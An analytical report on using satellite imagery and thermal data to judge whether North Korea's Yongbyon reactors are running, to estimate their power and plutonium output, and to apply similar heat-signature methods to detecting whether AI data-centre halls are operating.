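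Lewis and Schmerler's list includes sharp images from 25 days. If one sharp image in five showed a truck at the site, the chance that no truck would appear on any of the 25 days would be 0.4 percent. Neither they nor 38 North mention tankers, new tanks or smoke at the ELWR. They may not have been looking for these signs, but the images are commercial, so anyone could buy them and check. The IAEA saw deliveries to the new support buildings south of the reactor, and vehicles moving between those buildings and the ELWR, but it didn't identify the cargo.

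The heater might have run only part of the time, since the photographs show water flowing on 36 days but not whether it was warm on all of them. A heater that ran a tenth of the time would have needed only about 315 tonnes of oil, or 16 truckloads, which analysts could easily have missed. But it would also have had to be on whenever someone checked the temperature. If all three HotSat-1 images showed warm water, the chance that such a heater was on for all three is one in a thousand. If the heater ran half the time, the chance rises to one in eight, but the oil needed rises to nearly 1,600 tonnes.

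A reactor's water can also be heated without a chain reaction. Operators normally carry out hot tests on a pressurised water reactor by running its main coolant pumps until friction warms the water. In a large plant, those pumps add heat equal to about half a percent of the reactor's full power. The same share of the ELWR's 100 megawatts would be 0.5 megawatts, which would warm a flow of one cubic metre of river water per second by only 0.12°C.

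Steam from the coal-fired plant that serves Yongbyon's plutonium plant isn't a good candidate, because that plant seems to have been idle at the time.

Electric heating is the hardest alternative to rule out. It needs no trucks or chimney, and it could explain the hot spot at the switchyard. But 21 megawatts is most of the 25 to 30 megawatts of electricity that the ELWR is supposed to produce. 38 North estimates that the reactor's full output would supply about 100,000 North Korean households, so the heating would use as much electricity as 70,000 to 84,000 households. A country with chronic power shortages would need a good reason to do that for weeks. Testing the closed loops hot would take only enough power to replace the heat lost from the pipes. Operators would need to send 21 megawatts to the river only to test the condenser under a heavy load, and that wouldn't take two months.

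### South Korea's assessment

South Korea's government agreed with the IAEA, though in vague terms. On 28 December 2023, its defence minister, Shin Won-sik, told local media that the reactor appeared to be in "trial operation" and that he expected it to be fully operational by the following summer, according to SpaceWar's *N. Korea's new nuclear reactor likely fully operational next summer* (2023). The defence ministry confirmed his comments but didn't publish its evidence.

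"Trial operation" could mean a reactor at low power or a plant with no fuel in it, so the statement is little evidence that the reactor was running. The forecast was also too optimistic, since in August 2024 the IAEA described the reactor as operating intermittently and still in commissioning. South Korea has since continued to rely publicly on the agency's account of Yongbyon, for example in a joint statement with the United States and Japan, *Trilateral Statement delivered by the United States* (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2026).

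### Two years of stopping and starting

The steady flow lasted about five months. The IAEA saw the reactor shut down in mid-March 2024 for about 30 days. Daily NK's *Satellite imagery suggests North Korea restarting test operations* also reported no signs of operation from mid-March to mid-April, and that they had returned by 27 April. KINAC's two warm readings at the outlet came soon afterwards.

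The flow then stopped and started several more times:

| Period | Water leaving the ELWR | IAEA's account |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2023 to mid-March 2024 | Almost continuous | Commissioning; critical by December |
| Mid-March to mid-April 2024 | None | Shut down |
| Mid-April to August 2024 | Visible | Intermittent operation |
| Late August to mid-November 2024 | None | No dates given |
| Mid-November 2024 to early August 2025 | Visible in December, June and July | Stable operation, except for April |
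| 9 August to 23 November 2025 | None, except briefly around 13 November | Likely shut down |
| 24 November to December 2025 | Steady | No dates given |
| From late April 2026 | – | Operating again |

The water observations from 2024 and 2025 come mostly from 38 North and from Burkhard and Bridges, who wrote for the Institute for Science and International Security.

The IAEA and 38 North interpret this record differently. In September 2025, the IAEA (2025) told its board that the reactor had "continued in stable operation" apart from one month in April. 38 North had described the same pattern as testing in January 2025, and it was more explicit in November. Because the water kept stopping, it judged that the operators were still testing the ELWR and had not yet loaded any nuclear fuel.

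The IAEA and 38 North seem to be looking at much the same cooling water. Burkhard and Bridges quote an IAEA estimate that the ELWR ran for about 70 percent of the year to August 2025. According to 38 North's January 2025 analysis, the water was off from some time in August 2024 until mid-November. If that gap lasted two and a half months, then with the one-month shutdown in April the reactor was off for three and a half months and ran for 71 percent of the year.

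In its November analysis, 38 North probably meant that the water flow was interrupted at times from November 2024 to April 2025. One sentence could be taken to mean that the water was also off for that whole time, but 38 North's images from 9 and 24 December 2024 show water coming out.

Interrupted cooling water flow is weak evidence that the new reactor was only being tested, because it is also normal for a reactor in its first two years of operation. The 5 MWe reactor stops often too, and nobody doubts that it is fueled. Operators starting a new kind of reactor would probably have even more trouble.

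The warmth of the water is more useful, and 38 North's own observations are hard to reconcile with its position. It reported warm water near the ELWR's pump house on 24 December 2024, more than a year after the first warm discharges. If the reactor still had no fuel, the operators would have needed another source of heat for a second winter. The analysis from November 2025 doesn't mention a heater or discuss the IAEA's finding that the reactor had reached criticality.

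### The long stop in 2025

The last visible discharge before the long stop was on 8 August 2025. The IAEA's statement of 8 September still described stable operation and did not mention a new stoppage. In November, the IAEA said that stable operation had lasted until early August and that the reactor had probably been off since.

Burkhard and Bridges suggest that North Korea may have used the stop to replace some of the fuel. As of August 2026, Shin and colleagues had found no public information on whether any fuel has ever left the ELWR.

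Flooding may explain why the ELWR stopped discharging water. 38 North reports that floods in July and August broke the dam that keeps the river deep enough for the reactors' intakes. Workers pushed a temporary earth levee into the river in the second half of September, and by 13 November they were building a stronger dam. Water was coming out of the ELWR again that day. 38 North thinks the flooding didn't interrupt the reactors, and the 5 MWe reactor did keep running. But the larger ELWR would need much more water at high power, so its operators might have shut it down until the supply was secure. The dates fit this explanation, though that could be a coincidence.

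The discharge on 13 November was brief. Steady flow returned on 24 November, and Burkhard and Bridges interpreted the melted snow on 5 December as a sign that the reactor was running again.

The next reports are hard to reconcile. Cyprus Mail's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026) reports that Grossi, visiting Seoul on 15 April 2026, mentioned the "operation of a light water reactor" among the signs that North Korea was expanding its nuclear programme. The IAEA issued its yearly report on 28 August. Kurs' *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea*, a summary based on South Korean news coverage, says that the reactor had been operating again since the end of April after a break. That would put the restart about two weeks after Grossi's comments.

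Perhaps the reactor ran for part of the winter and stopped again before April, and Grossi was speaking loosely about the previous year or two. Or the IAEA may think the reactor was off from August 2025 until April 2026. In that case Burkhard and Bridges were wrong about December, and the water came from a pump test. Heat left over from before August couldn't have warmed the water noticeably. Even after two years at full power, the fuel would be giving off only about 80 kilowatts four months later, enough to warm a flow of one cubic metre of water per second by 0.02°C.

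### How strong the case is

The evidence favours a running reactor, more strongly now than in January 2024. Rough odds show why. They compare a running reactor only with heated tests, because the HotSat-1 images make cold pump tests very unlikely.

Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely. The cool dome and turbine hall favour heated tests, and a generous guess is that they are three times as likely if the reactor was off. The missing fuel supply favours a running reactor. If there was a 90 percent chance that analysts would have noticed and reported fuel trucks, tanks or smoke, the lack of such reports is ten times as likely if the reactor was running. Together, these give odds of 10 to 3 in favour of a running reactor, or 77 percent, though the possibility of electric heating would lower that somewhat. On those numbers, 38 North was right to keep both explanations open in January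 2024.

Since then the ELWR has discharged water for most of two years, with signs of warmth in both winters. If that is five times as likely with a working reactor as with a plant still waiting for its fuel, the odds of a working reactor rise to 50 to 3, a probability of 94 percent. Other numbers could be reasonable, but only fairly extreme ones would make testing the better explanation. The IAEA may also have unpublished evidence, such as intelligence from member states.

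In January 2024, 38 North proposed checking whether the ELWR's buildings got warmer as the reactor built up power. SatVu's HotSat-1 satellite had already failed by then, but the company's newer satellites could provide a good test this winter with a few night images, some taken while cooling water is flowing and some while it is stopped.

It is less certain that the reactor is running now. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) referred in September to its continued operation, but it was responding to the IAEA's August report and added no evidence. In November the agency's news was about uranium enrichment. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that North Korea had finished the outside of another extension to its plant at Yongbyon. Even in the year to August 2025, when the IAEA thought the ELWR was mostly stable,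 it was off about 30% of the time.

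## Dating shutdowns and estimating power and plutonium

Nobody seriously doubts that the 5 MWe reactor has been running for most of the past five years, but it is harder to tell how much plutonium it has made. To estimate this, analysts combine years of separate sightings into an operating record, count the days the reactor ran, and multiply by its power. They know the number of days fairly well but very little about the power.

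### The operating record

Most of the dates come from the IAEA, though some are easiest to find in other people's summaries of its reports. Dominguez and Smart, in *North Korea appears to have restarted nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, says IAEA*, cover the findings from 2021. Beyond Parallel quotes the agency and the UN Panel of Experts on 2018, and Burkhard and Bridges give the agency's dates for 2024 and 2025. The latest entry is from 18 November 2026, when Grossi told the IAEA's board that the reactor was probably still in its seventh operating cycle, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). (He also said that the ELWR had been operating since April.)

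| Period | 5 MWe reactor | Length |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Restarted after six years off | – |
| February to April 2018 | Running, with a short stop each month | A few days each |
| Mid-August to late November 2018 | Running on and off | 3½ months |
| Early December 2018 to early July 2021 | No sign of running | 31 months |
| Early July 2021 to August 2024 | Running, with the stops in the next two rows | 37 months |
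| Late September to early October 2023 | Stopped | Up to 26 days |
| Year to August 2024 | Eleven other stops | A few days each |
| August to mid-October 2024 | Stopped, probably to change the fuel | About 2 months |
| Mid-October 2024 to November 2026 | Running, seventh cycle | 25 months so far |

The cycle number helps fill in the years that the table covers thinly. If the IAEA counts everything before the 1994 freeze as the first cycle, the second and third were the runs before and after the operators unloaded the fuel in spring 2005. The sixth began in July 2021, which leaves the fourth and fifth for 2013 to 2018, so the operators must have changed the fuel once during those years.

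The length of a stop is the main clue to whether the operators changed the fuel. The core holds about 8,000 fuel rods, so emptying it in three days would mean removing nearly two a minute around the clock. The UN panel judged that the stops in early 2018 were too short for a fuel change and were probably for maintenance. The IAEA said the reactor had been off long enough after December 2018 for the operators to empty and refill the core. A long stop gives the operators time to change the fuel, but it doesn't prove that they did.

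38 North made a similar judgement in May 2024, probably wrongly, when it concluded that the 5 MWe reactor was likely being refuelled. It saw no water leaving the reactor's outlet on 4 April or 26 April, but the flow was back by 29 April. There had been similar pauses in spring 2023, and construction vehicles had been parked outside the reactor building. 38 North said the operators might only be doing maintenance.

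If the reactor was off from 4 to 26 April, the stop lasted at least 22 days. But the only stop longer than a few days that the IAEA saw in the year to August 2024 was in autumn 2023. The two pictures with no visible discharge may therefore show two separate short stops, with the reactor running in between. The 26 April picture was also one of Planet's coarser ones, so a weak discharge could have been invisible in it.

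### What happens between pictures

If analysts get one usable picture every five days and the reactor stops for three days, there is a 60 percent chance that a picture falls during the stop. Otherwise, every picture shows water coming out and the analysts miss the stop.

Even when a picture shows the reactor stopped, it doesn't date the start or end of the stop precisely. If the reactor was running in the pictures taken five days before and five days after, the stop could have lasted anywhere from an hour to almost ten days.

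More generally, if pictures come every N days and k of them in a row show no discharge, a single stop must have lasted between:

(k − 1) × N and (k + 1) × N days

The range of possible lengths is always as wide as two gaps between pictures, however long the stop was. This may be why the IAEA wrote that the stop in autumn 2023 lasted "up to" 26 days. If 26 days is the time between the last picture with water before the stop and the first one after it, and the pictures were five days apart, the stop could have been as short as 16 days.

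The eleven short stops could also be an undercount. The IAEA doesn't say how many pictures it had. With a picture every five days, analysts would catch only about six in ten three-day stops, so eleven sightings would suggest about 18 stops in all. With a picture attempted every day, analysts would miss a three-day stop only if clouds covered the site all three days, which happens in a Korean summer.

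### From running time to plutonium

The usual estimate is a single multiplication:

plutonium in grams = thermal power in megawatts × days × share of time running × 0.9

The factor of 0.9 means that the fuel gains 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, which is one megawatt of heat sustained for one day. This is a rule of thumb for graphite-moderated reactors fueled with unenriched uranium.

A rough calculation shows where the figure of 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day comes from. A megawatt-day is 86.4 billion joules. Splitting one uranium atom releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so a megawatt-day requires about 2.7 × 10²¹ splits. If each split led to one new plutonium atom, the fuel would gain 1.07 grams. The real figure is a bit lower because the graphite and other materials absorb some of the neutrons, others escape, and the reactor burns some of the plutonium it makes. It burns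 more of that plutonium the longer the fuel stays in, so 0.9 is too high for fuel that has spent many years in the core.

At 25 megawatts, with the reactor running 70 percent of the time, a year's production is:

25 × 365 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 5,749 grams, or about 5.7 kilograms

This is close to 38 North's figure of up to 6 kilograms a year. The 70 percent is an assumption and may be too low. If each of the eleven short stops in the year to August 2024 lasted three days and the long one lasted 26, the reactor ran for 84 percent of the year.

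| Thermal power while running | Plutonium a year, running 70% of the time | Plutonium a year, running 84% of the time | Warming of 0.6 m³/s of cooling water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 5.7 kg | 6.9 kg | 10°C |
| 20 MW | 4.6 kg | 5.5 kg | 8°C |
| 12.5 MW | 2.9 kg | 3.4 kg | 5°C |

Mistakes about short stops have little effect on the plutonium estimate compared with mistakes about power. Ten days of uncertainty about the autumn 2023 stop change the estimate by 225 grams at full power, and missing seven stops of three days each would change it by about 470 grams. Being wrong about the power by a factor of two changes it by nearly 3 kilograms every year.

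Disagreements about when a long run began or ended fall somewhere in between. 38 North saw no sign of the reactor running between spring 2018 and August 2021, but it suspected that North Korea had moved the outlet. The IAEA's account implies that the reactor kept running until mid-August 2018, and then on and off until late November. If 38 North's "spring" means the end of April, the reactor would have made about 1.7 kilograms of plutonium in the three and a half months to mid-August alone, assuming 25 megawatts and a 70 percent capacity factor. The IAEA also saw cooling water from early July 2021, about seven weeks before the 25 August picture in which 38 North first reported it. At the same rate, the reactor would have made another 0.8 kilograms in those weeks.

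On the same assumptions, the fuel now in the reactor had gained about 12 kilograms of plutonium by mid-November 2026, or 6 if the reactor ran at half power. North Korea can't use any of this plutonium in a bomb until the operators unload the fuel and the plutonium plant processes it.

The calculation is much less useful for the ELWR. Burkhard and Bridges think the reactor may have produced several kilograms of plutonium by August 2025, but say nobody can calculate the amount without knowing its power. The figure of 0.9 grams per megawatt-day doesn't apply either, because the ELWR probably uses enriched fuel. Their upper figure of 20 kilograms a year works out to about 0.55 grams per megawatt-day if the reactor runs at 100 megawatts all year.

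They also point out that North Korea could make plutonium in the ELWR in separate pieces of uranium, called targets. The operators could remove and replace these without a long shutdown, so analysts who wait for a long gap in the discharge before assuming that plutonium has left the reactor could miss the removal completely.

### Why the power is so hard to measure

A photograph of the cooling-water outlet would look much the same at full power and at half power if the operators kept the pumping rate constant. Calculating the reactor's heat output requires both the water's flow rate and its temperature rise, and nobody has published a good measurement of either at Yongbyon.

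Thermal images give a poor estimate of the temperature rise. The 4°C rise that Beyond Parallel found at the 5 MWe reactor's outlet in 2021, for example, was for water that the river had already diluted. The flow is even harder to estimate. An analyst could guess it from the channel's width and depth and the water's apparent speed, but a satellite image doesn't show the depth.

The errors also multiply. If an analyst estimates a flow of half a cubic metre a second, give or take 50%, and a temperature rise of 10°C, give or take 3°C, the best estimate of power is 21 megawatts, but the true figure could be anywhere from 7 to 41. That range includes both full power and less than a third of it.

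Measuring the river's temperature further downstream, where the discharge has fully mixed in, would require knowing the river's flow instead of the pipe's. The mixed water would also be so little warmer that Landsat data couldn't reliably distinguish full power from half power.

A better approach is to simulate the plume. Researchers at the Savannah River laboratory in South Carolina developed a computer model called ALGE that predicts how warm water from a power plant spreads, and compared its results with thermal images of American plants. In principle, an analyst can try different amounts of heat in the model until the simulated plume matches the real one. But those researchers could find out how much water an American plant was pumping, the water's depth and the weather. An analyst studying the Kuryong would have to guess most of this, and wrong guesses would make the heat estimate wrong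 too.

A change in power should be easier to detect than the power in megawatts is to estimate. If the gap between the plume's temperature and the river's is half what it was last month, the reactor is probably running at about half the power, as long as the pumps run at the same rate and the weather and river level are similar. Sharp night images from SatVu's satellites could show such a change, but the operators could spoil the comparison by switching a pump on or off.

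### Checks that don't depend on the water

To extract plutonium from the fuel, North Korea has to move the fuel from the reactor to the plutonium plant and run that plant for months. This work leaves separate signs that are a useful check on the shutdown dates inferred from the river.

The most visible sign of reprocessing is smoke from the coal-fired steam plant that serves the plutonium plant. According to Dominguez and Smart, the IAEA expects a full core to take about five months to process. That figure is based on design information North Korea gave the agency in 1992 and fits the campaigns North Korea announced in 2003, 2005 and 2009. The steam plant ran from mid-February to early July 2021, which the IAEA concluded was consistent with the time needed to process a full core.

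Shorter runs of the steam plant point to something other than reprocessing a whole core. Smoke rose from the stack between 27 April and 8 May 2018, which the IAEA considered too short a time to reprocess a whole core. The plant ran intermittently again from late June to late August 2023, and the IAEA attributed this to waste treatment or maintenance. 38 North seems to have missed the 2023 run, since it wrote in May 2024 that smoke had last appeared in July 2021. Smoke, like a stop in the cooling water, can go unseen in the gaps between images.

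Steam confirms that a core came out of the reactor, but it is a poor indicator of when. The 2021 reprocessing campaign began 26 months after the reactor stopped, while the next began in late January 2025, about five months after the reactor stopped in August 2024. Burkhard and Bridges report that the smoke ended some time after June, chemicals arrived at the plant during the campaign, and other signs of reprocessing continued until September. The campaign was long enough to reprocess a full core, which supports the IAEA's view that the operators changed the fuel in autumn 2024.

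Burkhard and Bridges suggest that campaign yielded 4 to 6 kilograms of plutonium, which is puzzlingly low. The fuel had been in the reactor from July 2021 to August 2024, about 1,130 days. At 25 megawatts and a 70 percent capacity factor, it should have contained nearly 18 kilograms.

The reactor may have run at much less than its nominal power. To produce only 4 to 6 kilograms of plutonium in that time while running 84 percent of the days, it would have had to average about 5 to 7 megawatts. This would also weaken the case that the ELWR was running, because the heat in the ELWR's plume is judged by comparison with the 5 MWe reactor's. The ELWR's larger and warmer plume in December 2023 might then have carried well under 20 megawatts, which a smaller oil heater could have produced.

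Another possibility is that North Korea processed only some of the fuel in 2025. Trucks or containers were at the building that receives spent fuel on 24 November and 8 December that year, midway through the reactor's seventh cycle, when it wouldn't normally have been unloading. Northeast Herald's *UN nuclear watchdog warns lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks*, which is undated but from no later than April 2026, cites Grossi as saying that reprocessing had likely resumed. If that was a new campaign, leftover fuel from the sixth cycle is the obvious source.

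Or the estimate may be too low. Burkhard and Bridges don't show how they reached it, beyond saying that it is reasonable for such an old reactor, and it looks a lot like one year's production, so it is a poor basis for inferring the reactor's power. Still, 4 and 18 kilograms are both defensible figures for the same fuel, so the dates alone leave the amount of plutonium very uncertain.

Deliveries of carbon dioxide, the reactor's coolant, are another possible clue. An old gas circuit leaks and needs topping up, so tankers arriving at the reactor would suggest that the operators were running it or preparing to. But a delivery could also be for refilling the circuit after maintenance, and it wouldn't show how much power the reactor was producing.

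Governments have sources that satellites can't replace, but they can misread a shutdown too. In early October 2023, South Korean newspapers reported that American and South Korean intelligence had noticed the reactor stop in late September and suspected that the operators were removing fuel to extract plutonium. The IAEA also saw the stop, but the suspected reason was probably wrong, because the steam plant stayed idle for at least the next ten months and the IAEA dates the fuel change to August 2024.

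The UN Panel of Experts used to publish some of this kind of information. It could report what member states told it alongside its own reading of satellite images, and it gave approximate dates for short reactor shutdowns. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, and the panel closed at the end of April. Eleven countries set up a replacement outside the UN that October, but its first two reports covered North Korea's military cooperation with Russia and its cybercrime.

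The IAEA still reports on Yongbyon every year, but in less detail. In its 2024 report, it counted eleven short stops but didn't date any of them. Anyone repeating Beyond Parallel's 2024 study with newer thermal images would lack even the panel's rough dates, and would often have to use the cooling water to find the short stops first.

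## What an AI computing hall would show to the same sensors

To tell from orbit whether a known AI computing hall is running, analysts would look for waste heat, as they do at Yongbyon. Finding an unknown hall is a separate problem. Some of the signs seen at the Kuryong River would also appear at the hall, but which ones would depend mostly on how the operators cool it.

### How much computing makes as much heat as a reactor

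Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. A power plant sends some of its reactor's energy away along a power line, but the data signals leaving a computer carry almost no energy. A hall that draws 25 megawatts, including its pumps and fans, therefore gives off as much heat as the 5 MWe reactor makes at full power, and a hall that draws 100 megawatts gives off as much as the ELWR makes.

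Neither would be a large AI site by 2026 standards. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, says 100 megawatts can power 40,000 of its new Rubin processors. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives plans for a 5-megawatt hall with 1,152 of the same processors.

| Hall | Heat | Processors at Supermicro's density | Processors at NVIDIA's density |
|---|---|---|---|
| As hot as the 5 MWe reactor | 25 MW | 5,760 | 10,000 |
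| As hot as the ELWR | 100 MW | 23,040 | 40,000 |

The two companies probably make different assumptions about how heavily the chips are used. Each rack holds 72 processors, so NVIDIA's figure comes to 180 kilowatts per rack, including its share of the rest of the building's power. Supermicro sizes the cooling alone for 227 kilowatts per rack.

The largest AI sites release far more heat than anything at Yongbyon. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, an August 2026 entry in that research group's public database, estimates that the computers at a site in Memphis, Tennessee, draw 946 megawatts. Epoch AI also says that cooling and other equipment typically add 20 to 50 percent to what the computers draw. Colossus 2 would then shed about 1,140 to 1,420 megawatts of heat, at least 45 times as much as the 5 MWe reactor. The computers at the database's 99 sites draw an average of about 160 megawatts per site,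 so a site of average size sheds more heat than the ELWR.

A hall that makes its own electricity would be even hotter. If gas turbines turn 35 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, supplying 25 megawatts takes 71 megawatts of fuel, and the other 46 megawatts leave mostly in exhaust at several hundred degrees. The turbines would be easier to spot than the cooling equipment. But they don't have to be next to the hall, and the ones for Colossus 2 are across the state border in Mississippi.

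### River water, towers and dry coolers

A computing hall cooled by river water would look a lot like Yongbyon. It would need an intake, pumps and an outlet, and the warm water it discharged would keep part of the river free of ice. Satellites are already used to look for such discharges from ordinary power stations. *ECOSTRESS Aquatic Applications*, by Longenecker, Meiseles and colleagues, lists this among the uses of ECOSTRESS, a NASA thermal sensor on the International Space Station.

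The water temperature could be quite different, though. A turbine works best when its condenser is cold, so a power station has a reason to use plenty of river water and warm it only slightly. NVIDIA's new chips can run on cooling water that enters at 45°C, so a heat exchanger could warm a small stream of river water by 30°C. Removing 25 megawatts would then take only 0.2 cubic metres a second, a third of the flow needed at a 10°C rise. The smaller flow would make less foam, but it would stand out more in a thermal image if the outlet were small enough to keep the warm water concentrated. Operators could also pump 3 cubic metres a second and warm it by only 2°C, which would make the heat harder to detect but the flow easier to see.

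Most large data centres send their heat into the air. Some use evaporative towers, which work like the one North Korea blew up in 2008. Shedding 25 megawatts this way would use up about 900 tonnes of water a day. An aerial photograph published by Georgia Tech shows steam above rows of data-centre cooling towers. As at Yongbyon, the steam could be invisible in warm or dry air.

Dry coolers work like car radiators. Hot water from the hall runs through tubes, and fans blow outside air over them. Nothing evaporates, so there is no plume and no outlet. The new chips make this easier, because even 35°C summer air is 10°C cooler than the water they need. NVIDIA advertises the high water temperature partly for this reason. Business Today's *Nvidia says its new liquid cooling system can reduce water and energy* (2026) quotes the company's director of data centre cooling as saying its design for whole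 AI sites has "zero water consumption".

Dry-cooled halls have so many fans because air carries little heat for its volume. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, and warming a kilogram of it by one degree takes about 1 kilojoule. Removing 25 megawatts with air that warms by 10°C therefore takes about 2,100 cubic metres of air a second, roughly 3,500 times the volume of water needed for the same job.

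The 10°C figure is realistic. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports measurements around four data centres near Phoenix, with capacities of 36 to 169 megawatts. Air left their cooling equipment 8 to 14°C warmer than the surrounding air. The researchers drove cars with temperature sensors through nearby neighbourhoods and found that air downwind averaged 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer than air upwind. They could detect the difference up to about 500 metres away.

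A thermal sensor would measure the temperature of the fans, the casings and perhaps the hot tubes underneath, rather than that of the warm air. If the air leaves at 5 metres a second, the fan openings for a 25-megawatt hall would total about 415 square metres. That is 4 percent of a Landsat pixel, so surfaces 10°C warmer than their surroundings would raise the pixel's reading by only 0.4°C. Landsat detected the warm water from the 5 MWe reactor in 2021, but it would probably miss a dry-cooled hall that sheds the same amount of heat. In an image from one of SatVu's HotSat satellites, the fan openings would cover an area equal to about 34 pixels.

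| Sign at Yongbyon | Hall cooled by a river | Hall with evaporative towers | Hall with dry coolers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water or foam at an outlet | Yes | At most a small drain | No |
| Open water in river ice | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Steam | Over the outlet in freezing air | Over the towers in cold, damp air | No |
| Melted snow | Around the outlet | On and near the towers | On the coolers |
| Warmth in a thermal image | In the river | At the towers | At the coolers |

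The hall's roof would be a poor guide in all three cases, because pumps carry most of the heat out of the building before it reaches the roof, and data centres often have pale roofs that reflect sunlight. Snow on the coolers would be more useful. It should soon melt on coolers with hot water inside, so snow on one row but not the next would suggest that only part of the hall was on. However, on a freezing day operators might need only some of the coolers, even with every computer running.

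### Counting the fans

Cooling equipment is large and stands outdoors at most AI sites, so analysts can count it in an ordinary photograph. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group turns the count into an estimate of power. It compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

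IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is what the computers draw. The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies, lighting and similar equipment. To get the whole site's power, Epoch AI usually multiplies the IT power by 1.2 for sites run by the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others.

At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A site permit lists how much water the towers can handle, which converts to about 212 megawatts. By this estimate, one of these towers could cool the 5 MWe reactor, and four could cool the ELWR.

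The method is usually less exact than that. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of it. Epoch AI had used some of the same figures to adjust the model, so the errors at a new site could be larger. Epoch AI thinks 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when the estimate is 100 megawatts, the true value would usually be between 71 and 140.

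The main risk is misidentifying the cooling equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method also fails at Amazon's standard cloud computing halls, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside.

Even a perfect count gives only the cooling that the owners have installed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that a photograph doesn't show how fast the fans are turning, and concludes that photographs are better for following construction than operation. A finished building isn't good evidence of operation either. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) describes four buildings in Texas that had roofs in March but that nobody had confirmed were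 operating.

Installed cooling is more useful as an upper limit, because computers that make more heat than the coolers can remove soon have to slow down or stop. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* used it this way, reporting that satellite images suggested the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling at the time. The limit rises on cold days, when the same coolers can remove more heat.

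At Yongbyon, analysts can often see that water is flowing but can't measure how much heat it carries. At a data centre, they can estimate the maximum heat fairly well from a good photograph, but the photograph may not show whether the computers are on.

### Thermal images of a bitcoin mine

A sharp thermal image could supply the missing evidence. SatVu (2025) published one of a site in Rockdale, Texas, and said it showed which parts were active and which were dormant. The chillers, transformers and electrical yards each had their own heat patterns. If one cooler is hot and the one next to it isn't, sunshine or weather is unlikely to be the cause.

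The site is a bitcoin mine, not an AI data centre, and its size makes it an easy target. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* gives its capacity as 700 megawatts, 28 times the heat output of the 5 MWe reactor. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from HotSat-1, which failed in December 2023, so it is not recent.

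SatVu sells thermal satellite monitoring to investors who want to know when a data centre starts up. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says its satellites can detect when the cooling comes on, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. It also says the monitoring works "regardless of weather", which can't be right because clouds block thermal infrared.

HotSat-2's first published images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), show three sites, none of which is a data centre. One is a Cuban oil refinery, which the satellite photographed two days before the government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude. This is an encouraging example of detecting a plant's activity early, but a refinery has much hotter equipment than a computing hall.

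SatVu hasn't published how often analysts using its images misjudge whether a data centre is running. This would be easier to test than it was at Yongbyon, where outsiders didn't have the operating records. Data centre owners know how much electricity each building used each hour. If some of them shared those records, SatVu could photograph their halls by day and by night, in different seasons, and ask analysts who hadn't seen the records to judge which halls were running.

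Heat from a new hall would need particularly careful interpretation, because engineers commonly test the power and cooling before the servers arrive. They use load banks, which are large electric heaters that warm the coolers just as running chips would. The ambiguity is similar to the dispute over heated tests at the ELWR, except that testing with heaters is routine at data centres. A hot cooler is therefore good evidence that a hall is using electricity, but slightly weaker evidence that it is computing.

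### Does the land around data centres get warmer?

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) looked for data centres' heat in free satellite images, using land temperatures from 2004 to 2024 on a grid of 500-metre squares. For each of thousands of data centres outside dense cities, it compared the temperature after opening with the average over the preceding years. The land was about 2°C warmer on average after opening, and the paper reported a rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometres away.

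Computers almost certainly didn't cause all that warming, though a known hall would be very easy to monitor if they had. Builders replace grass with roofs and car parks, which get much hotter in the sun even if the building is empty. If these surfaces are 20°C hotter than grass, as the writer Andy Masley assumes, covering only a tenth of a 500-metre square with them would raise its average temperature by 2°C.

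Masley also calculated that a 100-megawatt data centre would supply only 12.5 watts per square metre even in the impossible case where all its heat went into the ground within 1.6 kilometres. That is too little to produce the roughly 1.5°C of warming that the study found at that distance, which would take at least 15 watts per square metre because warmer ground loses heat faster. Masley's more realistic guess is that 2 to 5 percent of the heat reaches the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05°C.

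Most of the data centres in the study were probably much smaller than 100 megawatts. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an analysis for the industry body Uptime Institute, puts them at around 10 to 20 megawatts. Twenty megawatts spread evenly over a circle 4.5 kilometres in radius is 0.3 watts per square metre. By Masley's method, that would warm the ground by about 0.03°C rather than 1°C.

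The average temperature jumped at about the time the data centres opened, which is puzzling because construction takes many months and operators usually add servers gradually. Masley first suggested that builders put on the roofs and paved the car parks at the end, but later dropped the part about roofs and called the jump "a deep mystery". The opening dates in the database may be unreliable. Whatever the reason, a sudden jump to a steady temperature doesn't look like a site slowly filling up with computers.

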